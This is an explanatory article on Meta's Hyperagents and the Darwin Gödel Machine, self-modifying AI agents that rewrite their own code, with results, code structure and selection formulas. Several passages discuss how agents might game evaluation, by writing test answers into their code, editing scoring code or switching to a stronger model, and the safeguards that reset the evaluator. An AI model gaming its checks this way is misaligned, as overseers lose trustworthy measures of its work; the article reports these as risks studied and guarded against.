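# Hyperagents: self-improving AI agents from Meta and university researchers

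## Background: the announcement and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Hyperagents are AI programs that solve tasks and also rewrite the code they use to improve themselves. One part of a hyperagent does the assigned task, for example predicting whether a conference will accept a research paper. Another part edits the program to produce new versions. Both parts are in the same program, so the editing part can also edit itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced the design in *Hyperagents* (2026) and tested it on coding problems, reviewing papers, writing reward functions for a simulated robot, and grading Olympiad-level math solutions.

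The eight authors submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 19 March 2026. The PDF is dated 23 March, and Meta's page for the work, *HyperAgents*, is dated 24 March. A revised version followed on 3 November. Meta's page lists arXiv as the publisher and doesn't mention a conference. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lists the paper's predecessor, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, for 2026. The two papers have the same lead author and are easy to confuse.

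Three of the eight authors did the work as interns at Meta: Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, Bingchen Zhao of the University of Edinburgh, and Wannan Yang of New York University. Zhang took the lead in conceiving the study, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript, while Zhao and Yang helped design and run the experiments. The other five gave feedback on the method and the text. Jakob Foerster, Sam Devlin and Tatiana Shavrina work at Meta, Minqi Jiang took part while at Meta, and Jeff Clune runs the British Columbia lab where the Darwin Gödel Machine began. The code and experiment logs are public.

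### Models, agents and frozen weights

A foundation model, such as Claude or GPT, is a large neural network that a company has trained on an enormous body of text and other data, and that people can use for many purposes. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Weights are "frozen" when nobody adjusts them further, and they stay frozen throughout the hyperagent experiments.

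In this literature, an agent is the program around the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define the term broadly as any computable program, whether or not it uses foundation models, external tools or learned components. In practice, a coding agent can be a small set of Python files. The program sends the model a written prompt, runs any commands in the model's reply, returns the output, and repeats until the model produces an answer. A programmer or another program can edit any part of this code.

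"Self-improvement" here therefore means only that the program gets better at using a model, while the model itself stays the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) envisaged agents that produce new models by rewriting their own training scripts, but left this for later because training a foundation model takes so much computing. They accepted that, as a result, the underlying model's abilities limit what the program can achieve.

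### The regress of improvers

The obvious way to build a self-improving system has two layers: a base system that does the task, and a meta agent that modifies the base system. The people who build the meta agent decide what information it receives, what kinds of change it proposes and how it makes them. Those decisions stay fixed however much the base system changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. The programs' neural networks improved over many games, but the learning algorithm remained the one that humans had designed.

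Adding a second improver to improve the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second one is then fixed, and improving it would take a third. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this an infinite regress and use self-reference to avoid it. A system that can analyze, modify and evaluate itself, including the part that does the modifying, doesn't need another improver.

A fixed improver limits a system in practice because it searches with the same methods and skill in its eightieth round as in its first, so one would expect the easy gains to run out. The news site The Decoder, in *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, wrote that such a system "can never outgrow the boundaries of that fixed mechanism." That seems too strong wherever the improver writes code in a general-purpose language, since it could in principle produce any program. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments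 provide one measurement of how soon the easy gains run out.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known theoretical answer to the regress is the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber (2003) described it in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential formulas inspired the design.

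The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be quite poor, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof that carrying out the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher. This avoids a regress because no part of the software sits permanently above the rest.

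In Schmidhuber's target statement, "leaving the code as it is" includes the option of searching on and finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now beats leaving the code alone therefore also proves that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal relative to its axioms and resources, so the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good only when compared with similar changes.

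The design depends on finding proofs, and Schmidhuber acknowledged the limits this imposes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. So even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove, and with limited computing power it must also ignore those whose proofs would take too long to find.

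The practical obstacle is proving in advance that a change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of adding tools, such as code search or a test runner, to a coding agent. The effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would require axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights responds to an unfamiliar tool. Nobody knows how to write such axioms, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

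### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that rewrites its own code without first having to prove that the change will help. In its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI described the system as "something more feasible." The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes its code and then tests whether the change helped. Tests, unlike proofs, can mislead, and a system that builds only on its current best version may get stuck. The DGM therefore keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them, which accounts for the "Darwin" in its name.

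The process starts with a single, deliberately simple coding agent that has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits files, though at first it can only display or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. The DGM picks a stored version as the parent, favoring versions that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. A separate foundation model studies a record of the parent's failures and writes down one improvement to make.
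3. The parent carries out that improvement on its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and if it does well enough it goes on to a larger set.
5. If the new version still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real issues reported in Python projects on GitHub, and the agent must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. Polyglot covers several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and mostly asks for a solution written from scratch in one file. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all self-editing and for the SWE-bench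 tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks. Both models have since been superseded several times.

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. It rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Some of the improvement may have been specific to the tasks used for selection, which would explain the smaller gain on the full benchmark. At the time, the system's best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it trailed the best closed systems.

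The changes behind these numbers are familiar software engineering. The DGM enabled its editing tool to show a range of lines and replace a particular string. It also added a workflow in which the agent makes several attempts at a task, takes earlier attempts into account, and has a model choose the best result. In the lineage that led to the final SWE-bench agent, two versions scored lower than their parents before later versions surpassed all earlier ones.

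Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed to find out which ones mattered. In a fixed-improver version, the initial agent made every edit. A no-archive version always built on the latest working agent, and a greedy version always built on the highest-scoring agent.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No-archive version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
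| Fixed-improver version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The fixed-improver row is the relevant measurement for the regress. On SWE-bench, an improver that never changed produced 19 of the 30 points gained, mostly in the early iterations before progress tapered off. Letting the improver evolve added the other 11. On Polyglot, the fixed improver gained 14 points and letting it evolve added 10. A fixed improver therefore seems to limit progress, but in coding at least, agents can improve substantially before reaching that limit, and the archive matters at least as much as the self-editing.

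These differences are tentative. The systems ran for the same number of iterations, but a full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, against roughly $10,000 for the fixed-improver or the no-archive version. The SWE-bench comparison also appears to use only one run per system. The researchers reported repeated runs only for the much cheaper Polyglot set-up, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

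There is fairly good evidence that the gains on SWE-bench were general. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent using the same newer model. With o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 33.0% and the initial agent 23.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, which is close to what the system achieved by evolving on Polyglot directly. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

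### The instruction step

In the second stage of each iteration, a separate model decides what the coding agent should change. It works from a long prompt that the researchers wrote and that the DGM cannot edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, which they had found to reason better than the other available models.

For SWE-bench, the prompt gives o1 a guide to the layout of the agent's files, the agent's source code, and the records of one failed attempt. These records are the running log, the GitHub issue the agent tried to resolve, the patch (set of code edits) it submitted, the official tests hidden from the agent, and the results of running those tests on the patch. The task is to identify "ONE detailed plan" that would make the agent better at coding in general.

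o1 has to answer in a fixed format with five fields. It summarizes what the agent did and where it ran into trouble, lists possible improvements, picks one and describes it in detail, suggests how to implement it in the existing code, and restates the proposal as a GitHub issue that a software engineer could implement. The coding agent then receives the implementation suggestion and the issue as its assignment.

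SWE-bench tasks are GitHub issues, so this last restatement gives the request for self-improvement the same form as a benchmark task. The only difference is that the coding agent has to change its own code.

The researchers also put a good deal of their own advice in the prompt. They ask for tools that work on any project, warn against loops that might never end, and advise against forcing the agent to use a particular tool, because it already picks suitable ones unprompted. For Polyglot they added reminders about the exact nesting of fields in a tool's description, apparently to prevent an error they had seen before. Showing o1 the official tests created a risk of cheating, since a proposal could in theory put the answers in the agent's code. The researchers inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this, and the gains on a different benchmark also make it less likely.

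Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the DGM as doing away with the fixed, handcrafted meta agent of earlier systems. A year later, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues described it as held back by this instruction step, which is itself fixed and handcrafted. Both descriptions are fair, because the agent that carries out a change evolves, while the procedure that decides which change to make stays the same throughout. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had noted in 2025 that nothing fundamental stopped the DGM from diagnosing its own failures, and they treated the separate step as a choice for that implementation.

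### Why the method suits coding

Even with a fixed instruction step, the DGM could become better at improving itself, because carrying out changes to its own program is a coding task and the benchmark measures coding skill. An agent that scores higher on the benchmark should therefore also be better at modifying itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this a key assumption of their work.

The DGM relies on this assumption when it selects parents. It favors high-scoring agents, and the parent does the editing. If high-scoring agents are also skilled editors, the editing improves with each generation, and the DGM doesn't need to measure editing skill directly.

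Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ask what would happen if the evaluation task were writing poetry. An agent that gets better at writing poems does not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. Such a system needs two components, a task agent that writes the poems and a coding agent that edits the program. Because the score is based on the poems, selection favors versions that write well. The quality of their coding agent has little effect on selection unless it gets so bad that the next versions fail to run. The same problem arises when the task is judging research papers or designing rewards for a robot.

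This argument counts only against compounding, in which progress on the task speeds up later progress. The poetry agent could still improve under an editor of constant skill, much as the fixed-improver version gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Some changes, such as making several attempts and keeping the best one, might help with both poetry and programming anyway. In the hyperagent experiments, the original DGM scores close to zero outside coding, partly because of the mismatch of skills and partly because its instruction prompt is about GitHub issues and coding ability, which is wrong for those tasks.

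The match is also imperfect within coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues break self-improvement down into analyzing failures, proposing a remedy and implementing it. Only implementation is plainly the skill that a coding benchmark tests. The task and self-editing aligned partly because the DGM's designers had assigned the analysis and proposal to o1, in a step that never changed.

The published results only partly support the assumption. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new versions that the full DGM produced could still edit code, against 32.5% in the fixed-improver version, which suggests that the evolved agents were more reliable editors. But the figure was also 32.5% in the no-archive version, where agents edited themselves too. The Polyglot experiment is harder to reconcile with the assumption. There, o3-mini took the tests while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-editing, so the score measured the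 agent's performance with a different model from the one that edited its code. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3% of the benchmark, compared with 32.0% for the initial agent with the same model. Most of the measured gain was therefore absent with the model that did the editing. Polyglot exercises differ from editing an agent's code, so this does not refute the assumption, but it does show that a rising benchmark score can be an imprecise measure of editing skill even when both tasks involve programming.

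Zhang, Hu and colleagues had named self-improvement outside coding as a direction for future work. The hyperagent design pursues this by removing the handwritten instruction step and making the whole improvement procedure part of the code that evolves. The procedure can then change, but the task score still does not measure how good the procedure is. If a hyperagent gets better at editing programs but not at reviewing papers, its own score does not rise, and the benefit can appear only in the scores of its descendants.

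## The hyperagent program: a task agent and a meta agent in one codebase

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed the hyperagent as a single editable program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent solves a given set of tasks, and its score on them measures how good it is. The meta agent only modifies existing agents and generates new ones. Because the meta agent is part of the program, a hyperagent can rewrite the code it uses to decide what to change next. In the DGM, a handwritten step outside the agent makes that decision. The researchers put hyperagents into the DGM's search loop, with its archive of earlier versions, and named the result DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H.

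### The released code

The code is public on GitHub, in a repository called facebookresearch/Hyperagents. These are its main files and folders.

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `task_agent.py` | The task agent |
| `meta_agent.py` | The meta agent |
| `run_meta_agent.py` | A script that runs the meta agent and saves its changes |
| `generate_loop.py` | The outer search loop, which starts a run |
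| `agent/` | Code for calling foundation models, including the tools |
| `domains/` | Code for each kind of task, including the scoring |
| `utils/` | Helper functions that the other parts share |
| `analysis/` | Scripts for plots and analysis |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues license the code under Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, according to the README. Anyone may copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the authors and release their adaptations on the same terms. Meta's page for the work labels it "open source", but the usual definition of that term also requires permission for commercial use.

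The repository also contains the experiment logs, as a multi-part ZIP archive. They record the prompts, tool calls, model outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results. The logs are valuable because the experiments rely on commercial models that their makers can alter or withdraw, which may make an exact rerun impossible. For each version in a run, the system saves the code changes and a transcript of the session that produced them, so a reader can follow how a particular edit came about.

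### The starting program

The initial task agent makes one call to a foundation model and uses no tools. Mintlify's *Task agent*, a page of third-party documentation that reproduces the file, shows a prompt of only a few lines. It begins with "You are an agent", followed by the task data and an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured text format, in a field called "response". The program returns the contents of that field from the model's reply, or the word "None" if it can't find the field. It also reads the name of the task type, such as paper review, but doesn't use it, so every kind of task gets the same instructions.

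A program this simple can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. For example, it scores zero on paper review because its answers aren't in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement comes from fixing it.

The meta agent is even shorter. Its whole instruction to the model is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. The model has two tools. One is a shell that keeps its state between commands. The shell has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror. The other is a file editor that can display all or part of a file, create files, insert or replace text, and undo the last edit. According to Mintlify's *Meta agent*, a command can run for up to 120 seconds, and the session ends when the model stops calling tools or has made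 40 calls.

The editor gives hyperagents a small head start over the DGM, which had to develop line ranges and text replacement for itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that the meta agent receives the location of the code, the location of earlier evaluation results, and the number of iterations left. In the code, all three reach the function that runs the meta agent, but the prompt includes only the code's location and doesn't mention the earlier results or the remaining iterations. The Commonplace project's note *HyperAgents*, an independent review of the code, points this out, and the copy of the file in Mintlify's documentation confirms it.

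The model can still discover both inputs by opening `meta_agent.py`, which lists each one with a comment explaining it. It can then add them to the prompt for later generations by changing a line or two, and some evolved meta agents made such changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody asked for these abilities. The prompt contained no such request, but the researchers had already supplied the inputs and described their purpose in the code, which made the discovery much easier.

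Zhang, Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept both agents simple to avoid narrowing the space of possible improvements early with a particular design. In VentureBeat's *Meta researchers introduce hyperagents to unlock self-improving AI for non-coding tasks* (2026), Jenny Zhang adds a practical reason, saying that elaborate handmade improvers "can only improve as fast as humans can design and maintain them." Starting simple also makes it easier to tell where improvements came from, because any sophisticated machinery in a later version must have come from the model and the search.

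Because the initial program is so plain, some early iterations go to repairs that a programmer could make in minutes, and the improvement from the first score to the last includes the gains from those repairs. The plain start also makes the fixed-improver version of DGM-H a weak baseline, since it uses this first meta agent for every edit in the run.

The Commonplace note describes the system's self-improvement as mostly "externally selected code mutation". On this view, the meta agent makes changes with little analysis, and improvement comes mainly from the outer loop, which tests the results and keeps the good ones. That seems a fair account of the first generation, but the note covers only the starting code. The account fits later generations less well if their meta agents read past results before deciding what to edit.

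### One modification from start to finish

Suppose the search loop has chosen version A as the next parent. The loop first starts a fresh Docker container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, with the original code inside. The system stores each later version as a patch, a file listing the lines changed from the parent version, so the loop rebuilds A by applying its ancestors' patches in order, then A's own.

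The loop then runs A's meta agent on A's code for up to six hours, according to Mintlify. The fixed-improver version differs only at this step, where it runs the original meta agent instead of A's.

A's meta agent can read the whole codebase, including its own source, and the archive of earlier versions with their results on the training tasks. It has no access to the test tasks, which the researchers keep for the final evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the editing in every experiment except the coding one, where Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match the DGM. They estimate that 100 iterations of self-modification use 33 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 330,000 per iteration. In the joint run on paper review and robot rewards, scoring the new versions adds another 506,000 tokens per iteration, for a total of about 84 million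 over 100 iterations.

During the session the meta agent can edit any file in the codebase. When it finishes, `run_meta_agent.py` restores the `domains/` folder, which undoes any changes to the scoring code. The script saves the remaining differences from A as a new patch. The child, B, is A with that patch applied.

A patch can be small. One of the patches that produced the best paper-reviewing agent added steps for the model to follow, told it to give its reasoning as well as its answer, and made the program use the raw reply when it found no valid JSON. A later patch gave paper review its own prompt, which listed five criteria and required the answer to be exactly "accept" or "reject".

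Before scoring B, the loop checks that Python can import both of B's agents. If either import fails, B gets no score and cannot become a parent. According to Mintlify, the scoring code also requires a class named exactly `TaskAgent` and creates a new instance of it for each question. A hyperagent may rewrite everything inside the class, but renaming the class causes an error.

The import check is loose, because a file can import without errors and still fail when it runs. The DGM kept only versions that could still edit code. DGM-H checks only that the new meta agent loads and then scores only the task agent, so a version with a good task agent and a useless meta agent can enter the archive and become a parent. If that meta agent then makes no changes, the iteration is wasted because, according to Mintlify, the loop skips the evaluation when the patch is empty.

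### Metacognitive self-modification

When a hyperagent changes the procedure it uses to make later changes, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this "metacognitive self-modification". In psychology, metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. Here the term covers edits to the meta agent, but not edits that affect only how the program solves its tasks.

An edit to the meta agent takes a generation to have any effect. Suppose A's meta agent adds the location of past results to the meta agent's prompt. The new line goes into B's copy of `meta_agent.py`. The session that wrote it continues under the old prompt, because Python loaded A's code when the session began. B's score doesn't reflect the new line either, because scoring runs only the task agent. A model receives the new prompt only if the loop later chooses B as a parent, and the first score the prompt can influence is that of B's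 child.

The loop selects parents by task score, so a good edit to the meta agent is more likely to survive in a version that also has a good task agent. A harmful edit can survive the same way, and the loop can reject it only indirectly, when that version's children score badly.

Code that both agents share is an exception. According to Mintlify, the task agent and the meta agent call the model through the same function. If an edit makes that function handle failed calls better, B's own score may rise at once, and B's meta agent benefits too. DGM-H therefore keeps some of the link between task skill and editing skill that the DGM relied on, but only for shared parts of the program.

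The position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) defines metacognitive learning as an agent's intrinsic ability to evaluate, reflect on and adapt its own learning processes. The first hyperagent only partly meets this definition. It can adapt how it improves, but it has no routine for evaluating or reflecting on that process and would have to write one.

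Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker standard. Their comparison of methods lists even the fixed-improver version as having metacognitive self-modification. Versions in that system can contain an edited meta agent, but the original meta agent makes all the changes. Used this way, the term describes which code can be edited, whether or not the edits make the system better at improving.

### What a hyperagent can and cannot change

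In an appendix to the paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues specify which parts a hyperagent can edit and which stay fixed.

| Part of the system | Can a hyperagent change it? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Includes the meta agent's own instruction |
| Output parsing and error handling | Yes | Minimal at the start |
| Tools | Yes | Starts with a shell and a file editor |
| Memory and logging | Yes | Starts with logs but no lasting memory |
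| Control flow | Yes | The order of steps, and the conditions for taking them |
| Number and organization of model calls | Yes, within a time limit | The task agent starts with one call per task |
| Foundation model and its weights | No | The researchers choose the models for each experiment |
| Evaluator | No | The system discards edits to the scoring code |
| Task data | No | Includes the split into training and test tasks |
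| Iteration budget | No | 80 for coding, 100 for paper review and robot rewards |
| Parent selection | Not in the main experiments | A side experiment makes it editable |

The fixed parts are meant to keep the system safe, prevent it from gaming its evaluation, and make different runs comparable. The amount of computing can still vary. A later version may call the model several times for a task that the first version handled with one call, so an iteration near the end of a run can use more computing than one near the beginning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe iterations as opportunities to generate a new agent and leave comparisons using equal amounts of computing for later work.

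The software enforces some parts of this boundary more visibly than others. A script reverses any edits to the evaluator after every session. According to Mintlify's *Generate loop*, parent selection is closed to editing unless the user changes a setting. It is less clear whether the choice of model is protected. Mintlify lists switching models among the edits a meta agent could make, which conflicts with the paper's appendix. In the starting code, the model's name is an ordinary argument that the task agent passes along with its prompt, and the import check would not catch a substitution. Switching to a stronger model could raise the score without the agent making better use of the original one. Someone could check the released logs to see whether this ever happened.

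### The claim about "any computable task"

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that hyperagents can "in principle self-improve for any computable task." A computable task is one that some program can carry out. They argue that a hyperagent can edit any of its code, and that the code is in Python, which is Turing-complete. Given enough time and memory, a Python program can therefore perform any computation that any computer can, so a hyperagent could turn itself into any program.

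This argument shows which programs a hyperagent could write, but not that the search will find a good one in a typical run of only 100 iterations. It also applies equally to the original DGM, whose agents were Python programs that could rewrite their own code. Yet the DGM scored close to zero on paper review and robot rewards until the researchers rewrote its instruction step by hand. Both systems are Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness can't explain any advantage hyperagents have over the DGM.

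The search also depends on a score, so each kind of task needs its own code to load the data, present it to the agent and grade the answers. According to Mintlify, the repository includes several kinds of task beyond those in the paper, such as web search, text-based games and writing mathematical proofs. According to the Commonplace note, "any computable task" still overstates what the code can do, because the supply of hand-built evaluations limits the range of tasks. In VentureBeat, Jenny Zhang advises companies to start with work that is "clearly specified and easy to evaluate". For less clear-cut work, Zhang suggests first using hyperagents to develop automated judges that reflect human preferences.

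Even an accurate score may not be enough, because the search needs some reward for partial progress. For example, a task might be to find the prime factors of one particular 2,048-bit number. The task is computable, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. But a wrong answer scores zero, however promising the method behind it, so until one version succeeded, the loop could not use scores to choose among them. The meta agent could still reason about the problem from the logs, but selection, which this design relies on heavily, would contribute almost nothing.

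Nothing in the starting hyperagent's instructions is specific to coding or any other task. A researcher who has a suitable scoring program can start the system on a new problem without writing the advice on what to improve that the DGM required. Whether the system then improves depends on the foundation model, the score and the length of the search.

Another objection is that a system with a fixed evaluator and search loop doesn't fully improve itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues agree that a fully self-referential algorithm should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including parent selection and evaluation. But they reply that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. They argue that DGM-H moves that boundary "substantially outward" by making the meta agent editable. They propose extending it in future work to include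 first the search loop and evaluation procedure, then the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

The comparison with the DGM supports this reply, since the code that decides what to change next was not editable in the DGM and is editable in DGM-H. But the reply doesn't support the claim about computable tasks. Making more of the code editable may also make a good combination of changes harder to find. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is allowed to replace all of its own software, whereas the regress of improvers in DGM-H still ends at a layer that people wrote and the system cannot edit. That layer controls which versions become parents and how versions are scored, while the hyperagent controls what changes from one version to the next.

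## The archive and the choice of which version to modify next

The search loop around the hyperagents is almost unchanged from the DGM. It picks a stored version to make the next edit, tests the resulting version and stores it.

### The loop, line by line

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the algorithm as about a dozen lines of pseudocode. In words, it goes like this.

1. Score the initial hyperagent on the tasks and make it the first entry in the archive, along with its score.
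2. Draw one or more parents from the archive.
3. Let each parent's meta agent edit a copy of the parent's code, with the whole archive available to read. This produces a child.
4. Score the child on the tasks.
5. If the child works, add it to the archive with its score. Otherwise drop it.
6. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, then return the archive.

A child "works" if it passes the import check. The pseudocode runs this check after scoring, but the released code runs it before, which avoids testing a program that cannot start.

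Most of the comparison systems change a single line. The fixed-improver version changes step 3, the no-archive version changes step 2, and the original DGM adds its instruction step before step 3.

No version leaves the archive, and the loop returns the whole archive. The researchers then run the test tasks on the version with the best validation score, or the best training score if there are no validation tasks.

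### Why weak versions stay

The archive accepts children that score lower than their parents because a useful change can take more than one modification. Suppose a meta agent splits paper review into two steps, first listing weaknesses and then deciding, but the program still reads its answer from the first step, so the score drops. A later version could fix one line and benefit from the new structure, but a search that kept only improvements would have discarded the broken version.

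Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lineages leading to their best agents pass through lower-scoring versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in the DGM's run on SWE-bench, where scores along the best agent's lineage dipped at iterations 4 and 56 of 80.

Dips alone don't prove that the search needed the weak versions, since noisy scores would also produce some dips. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, estimated this noise from the DGM's public logs. The DGM scored each agent only once. On SWE-bench, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points, of which noise accounts for perhaps 3.3. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A dip of two or three points could therefore be chance, but much larger dips probably reflect worse code.

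Comparisons between whole systems are better evidence for the archive. The greedy version of the DGM, which always built on its highest-scoring agent, ended about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench, though each version was apparently run only once. The version of DGM-H without an archive also did much worse than the full system.

A meta agent can also borrow from archived versions that are not its ancestors. In one math-grading run, the best grader is only five edits away from the starting program, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that those edits used insights and tools from earlier versions. The family tree can therefore understate how much a version drew from the rest of the archive.

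### The selection formulas

Parent selection is a weighted lottery. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compute each version's chance in four steps.

1. **Midpoint.** Average the three highest scores in the archive.
2. **Sigmoid.** Convert each score to s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))).
3. **Discount for children.** Divide by one plus the number of working children the version already has: w = s / (1 + n).
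4. **Normalization.** Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the chances add up to one.

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A version at the midpoint gets 0.5. One that scores 0.1 higher gets 0.73, and one that scores 0.3 lower gets 0.05. The 10 in the formula sets how steep the curve is.

For example, an archive might hold three versions, X, Y and Z, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The midpoint is 0.4. X already has four working children, and Y and Z have none.

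| Version | Score | Working children | Sigmoid value | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loop is about four times as likely to pick Y, the second-best version, as X, the best, because X already has four children. If X had none, the probabilities would be 0.53 for X, 0.44 for Y and 0.03 for Z. Y's advantage shrinks as it gains children, and X becomes the most likely pick again once Y also has four, ignoring the new entries those children add to the archive. Z keeps a small chance throughout.

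The moving midpoint is a change from the DGM, whose rule, according to Rong He, has the same form but a midpoint fixed at 0.5. With a fixed midpoint, the rule barely distinguishes between versions once most of them score well above it. Two childless versions with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would get sigmoid values of 0.95 and 0.88, so the loop would pick them almost equally often. With a midpoint of 0.75, the values would be 0.62 and 0.38. The moving midpoint also suits a system that handles several kinds of task, since a score of 0.5 may be excellent on one and poor on another.

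The discount counts only children that work. If a version's meta agent keeps producing programs that fail to load, the version's count stays at zero and the loop keeps treating it as unexplored. In the example, Y would keep its 77% chance after each failure. Counting this way is defensible, because a child that crashes reveals little about what the branch might produce. But the rule could waste many iterations on a version with a good task agent and a broken meta agent.

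Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the rule favors hyperagents that perform well and "generate strong descendants", but the formulas contain no term for the quality of descendants. Strong descendants enter the archive and compete on their own scores, but their parent gets no credit for them. The researchers have a measure that gives such credit, a "growth score", but use it only to pick hyperagents for the transfer experiments.

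### How far selection alone can go

The rule is based on the assumption that high-scoring versions make good parents. This could be true because a child inherits most of its parent's code, or because a better agent makes better edits. In the DGM's logs, Rong He found evidence only for the inheritance explanation. When two parents' SWE-bench scores differed by 10 points, their children's scores differed by about 6.5 points on average. But edits by high-scoring parents brought no larger gains than edits by low-scoring ones.

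Rong He then used a simulation to test whether selection could raise scores even if edits didn't improve the agent on average. Each simulated edit had a random effect with a mean of zero. The spread, noise and failure rate matched the real runs, and the rules for choosing parents and admitting children were the DGM's.

| SWE-bench run | Best score, simulated (median) | Best score, observed |
|---|---|---|
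| Full DGM | 51% | 50% |
| Fixed-improver version | 44% | 39% |
| No-archive version | 24% | 23% |

Selection among edits that are as likely to hurt as to help would therefore be enough to explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%. The simulation doesn't establish that this is what happened, because its settings came from the same runs it reproduces, and other explanations may fit equally well. Another of Rong He's tests also supports this explanation. Among 145 modifications that each began with one failed task, the new version solved that task 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the other tasks its parent had failed. However, the test can't detect an edit that helps with all failures equally, and the DGM's prompt did ask for general improvements.

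Self-editing did seem to help indirectly, by giving the loop more candidates. In the full DGM's run on SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. In the fixed-improver run, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the initial agent had trouble editing code that had become less like its own.

These results come from the DGM with an older model and a fixed instruction step, so they may not apply to hyperagents, some of which learn to study past results before editing. They show that a rising best score is weak evidence of skilled editing when the loop keeps every version and favors high-scoring ones. A convincing test has to change only the meta agent and keep the archive and selection rule the same, as the comparison with the fixed-improver version of DGM-H does.

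### Staged evaluation

Testing every child on every task would waste computation on programs that barely function. DGM-H gives each child a small first test and runs the full set of tasks only if the child passes.

| Kind of task | First stage | Needed to pass | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 10 tasks | More than 40% solved | 60 tasks |
| Paper review | 10 papers | At least one correct decision | 100 papers |
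| Robot rewards | 3 attempts at one task | At least one score above zero | 6 attempts |
| Math grading | 10 solutions | At least one correct grade | 100 solutions |

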